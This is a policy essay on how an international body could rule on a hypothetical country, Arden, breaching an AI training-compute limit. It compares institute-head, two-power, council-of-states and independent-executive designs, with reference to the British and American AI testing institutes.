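The institute says that for the other 50 days the chips were running finished models for customers. Nobody disputes the number of chips or the electricity bill, but neither shows what the chips were doing. The inspectors' readings of network traffic suggest training, but the detailed logs belong to the company. Testing the finished model wouldn't settle the matter either, because a poor score wouldn't prove that the training run was small. Rost points out that an evaluation can show that a model has a capability but can't prove that it lacks one.

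Suppose 35 governments have a say. Fourteen believe the inspectors and would vote that way. Nine, including Arden, would defend Arden. The other 12 depend on Arden's models and would rather abstain than risk losing them. Real governments have this worry too. In December 2026 Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He argued that frontier development was concentrated in the United States and China, and that acting alone could restrict Britain's access to it, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

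### How an honest certificate could be wrong

Arden's institute may have honestly certified what the company chose to show it. The real institutes in Britain and the United States depend on companies in much the same way.

According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. Rost adds that the institute can't block a release, and that nobody has to tell Parliament or the public when a company refuses access. In November 2026, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of legal powers over model access as one of ten gaps in British policy (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026).

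The American institute, part of the Commerce Department, also tests models under voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Companies often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which is deeper access than outsiders normally get. But companies grant access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. A company that the institute embarrassed might give it less access to its next model.

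Both governments also want their AI industries to grow. The American institute's 2025 mandate makes it the industry's main contact in government. It must also "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", according to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. If Arden's institute had the same mandate, defending the company against foreign inspectors would arguably be part of its job.

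Britain combines the two aims mostly at the department level. The *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*, which the technology department (DSIT) signed in December 2025, covers economic opportunities as well as security. It is voluntary and not legally binding, according to DSIT's press release (2025). The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes a related research agreement under which the institute and the company will share data and publish together. Joint research is a good way to learn how a company's models work, but it also means that the institute's staff may have to assess their own co-authors.

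In 2026 the White House asked officials at the American institute to report informally to one of its own offices, two former officials told the Associated Press in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (ABC News, 2026). The institute has no permanent head, has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems and gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Some people think being closer to the president could bring it more money and prominence. In September the White House had still not published the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and outsiders can't properly judge a certificate without reading the standard behind it.

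There is no evidence here that either institute has dishonestly cleared a model, and Rost rates the British institute's accountability as adequate, largely because it publishes so much. But a foreign government that received a certificate from Arden's institute would have to take a lot on trust.

### Institute heads decide by majority

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with institutes like Britain's, so suppose eleven institute heads sit on the council. A finding needs more votes for than against, and Arden's institute head has to step aside.

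The inspectors are on loan from the members' institutes, and they work from a file that Arden's institute compiled. To get the training logs, they have to ask Arden's institute, which has to ask the company. The institute, the company and Arden's government can each cause delays. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the American government had tested them. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. The administration had reversed its request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The delay was short, but the British institute could do little about it.

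If the ten remaining heads split roughly as the governments do, four vote for the finding, two vote against and four abstain, so it passes. But it would fail on a tie if two of the four supporters abstained or one changed sides. The supporters might be tempted to do either, because Arden's head will be back in her seat when their own certificates come up.

If the council announces only the result, Arden's institute can ask for a new technical review, which would take months and involve the same people. Even if the institute accepts the finding, it may have no legal power to make the company do anything.

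### Two powers with a veto each

In this design the council consists of Arden and its main rival, and the other 33 governments have no vote. The rival's inspectors and intelligence services gather the evidence against Arden. Arden's own vote is enough to block a challenge inspection, and if the rival reaches a conclusion anyway, to stop it from becoming the council's finding. The council doesn't have to publish anything.

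If the two countries have adopted the rules in Scher and colleagues' draft, the rival's inspectors can still refuse to approve Arden's next large training run, without a finding or anyone else's agreement. Arden can retaliate in the same way, and the dispute could stop most large training runs in both countries until they settle it. That risk may be a better deterrent than a critical resolution.

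The draft would also have made the dispute less likely. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations, so the disputed run would have been about 160 times the limit, and the rival's inspectors would have been on site before any run that needed approval. But the two powers could settle the dispute privately, and the other governments might never hear of it.

### A secretariat reports to a council of states

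In this design, a permanent secretariat employs the inspectors and a director-general sends their report to a council of 35 states, as at the IAEA. Arden has a seat and may vote. The finding passes by 14 votes to 9, with 12 abstentions. To defeat it, Arden would have to persuade five of the 14 supporters to abstain, which would produce a tie. Under the OPCW's stricter voting rule, the finding would fail without any lobbying.

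Arden's best chance is probably delay. The director-general may want more evidence before accusing a major funder, and the council may prefer to wait, as the IAEA's Board did for 15 months over Iran.

AI training limits can become outdated in that time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. After 15 months, it would be about a quarter of its original level. By the time the council reported Arden, other companies could therefore have legally trained a model as capable as the disputed one with about 0.4 × 10^26 operations, well within the limit.

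The council could prevent this by lowering the limit as methods improve. Scholefield and colleagues found some proposals to review such limits at least once a year and others to revise them as often as "every couple of months". A council that needs more than a year to deal with one violation would struggle to keep to either schedule.

The public sees the secretariat's report only when the council releases it. Arden can object to particular inspectors and call the finding political. If it is a permanent member of the Security Council, it can also veto any penalty there.

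### Executives whose finding stands

In the last design, five full-time executives run the monitoring body. They serve a single term and hold no national post. The body's own inspectors investigate, and Arden has 30 days to reply and hand over the logs. If it doesn't, the executives decide on the evidence they have. Three of the five must support a finding. They then publish it with their reasons, leaving out trade secrets. The finding stands unless two-thirds of the 35 states vote to overturn it within another 30 days, and Arden can't vote.

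Arden therefore needs the votes of 24 of the other 34 governments. Even if all 12 that would rather abstain joined its eight allies, it would have only 20 and would still need four of the 14 that believe the inspectors, so the finding stands. As with the rule for chemical weapons inspections, abstaining doesn't help the accused.

The deadline also means that keeping the logs secret would hurt Arden if they would have cleared it, whereas missing evidence usually helps the accused under the other designs. Scholefield and colleagues review a proposal by Miotti and Wasil that similarly requires developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety".

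But a wrong finding would be as hard to overturn as a right one. If the chips did train for only 40 days, Arden would need 24 governments to correct a technical mistake, and many of them couldn't follow the argument about network traffic. The treaty would therefore need to allow appeals to a court or a panel of outside experts. Pressure would also shift to the executives, because Arden would need only three of them to decide that the evidence is too uncertain. The way governments choose the executives would then matter even more than the way they choose the head of the IAEA.

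The table compares the results, assuming that no government changes its mind from one design to the next.

| | Institute heads | Two powers | Council of states | Independent executives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gathers facts | Inspectors on loan, with the home institute's file | Each power's own inspectors | The secretariat's inspectors | The body's own inspectors |
| Who can delay | Arden, its institute and the company | Arden | Arden, the director-general and the council | Arden, but only until the deadline |
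| Who votes | 10 of the 11 heads | Arden and its rival | 35 states, including Arden | Five executives, then 34 states |
| Votes that would save Arden | Two supporters abstain | Its own | Five supporters abstain | Three executives or 24 states |
| What the public sees | The result | Possibly nothing | The report, if the council releases it | The finding and the reasons |
| What Arden can do next | Ask for another review | Negotiate, or block its rival's training runs | Restrict inspectors, or veto penalties if it can | Appeal, or leave the treaty |
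| Result | Passes 4 to 2 | Blocked | Passes 14 to 9 | Stands |

### Would Arden join?

The strongest objection to independent executives is that a state like Arden would never agree to them. The few states that host leading developers would receive most of the inspections, while governments with no such industry could let a finding stand without harm to themselves. Under each of the other designs, a leading state keeps some protection, such as a veto, influence over the timetable, or colleagues who fear a finding against their own countries. Scher and colleagues accept that powerful states will join an agreement only if it suits their security and economic interests. The American institute's mandate to resist foreign regulation suggests how the US government might see those interests, and the United States voted against even the UN's AI panel, which has no power to inspect.

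Even a state that joined could leave after an unwelcome finding. Rost notes that a state can withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 90 days' notice, as North Korea did in 2003. Under a similar clause, Arden could leave in the time the disputed training run took.

One reply is that every leading state could be the accuser as well as the accused. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A government that accepts a limit therefore needs to know that its rival is keeping to it, and a finding that the rival can block is little help. This argument is good for a government that means to comply, but much weaker for one that wants to keep the option of cheating or trusts its own spies more than any international inspector. It also assumes that both powers want a limit, and Scher and colleagues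 concede that in mid-2025 neither was worried enough to agree to the halt they propose.

They also suggest offering members security and access to AI infrastructure, with economic sanctions as a stronger incentive. That could work well on medium-sized countries, but it would do little to attract the United States or China, which would supply most of the benefits and impose most of the sanctions.

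A more promising reply is to make a finding less damaging for the state that loses. As in the OPCW's Syrian cases, the executives could decide only whether Arden broke the limit and leave any penalty to the states, perhaps with a veto for the leading ones. Arden would risk embarrassment and perhaps losing some customers, but not sanctions it had no power to stop. Other governments would at least know what had happened and could protect themselves. The drawback is that a powerful state could break the limit, accept the bad publicity and keep the model.

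The treaty could also start small. Scher and colleagues propose stages that begin with transparency and confidence-building. The executives might at first rule only on whether a state had declared all its large data centres, and later on training runs. States could get used to adverse findings while the stakes were low, although the leading states might never agree to the later stages.

Some loss of participation may be worth accepting in exchange for independence. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the leading states would join a council of states, and that the council would uphold a correct finding half the time. The chance that they join and a correct finding is upheld is then 30 per cent. If independent executives would uphold nine correct findings in ten, they would do better as long as the leading states' chance of joining was above one in three. These numbers are invented,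 and the calculation leaves out the harm from wrong findings and the value of having rivals share information even when no finding follows.

Concessions to one leading state can also drive other countries away. The Council on Foreign Relations article discusses a proposal for an American standards body funded by the AI industry. Such a body would probably suit Washington and the companies, but the article predicts that allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would be reluctant to let it set international standards. China would presumably be even more reluctant.
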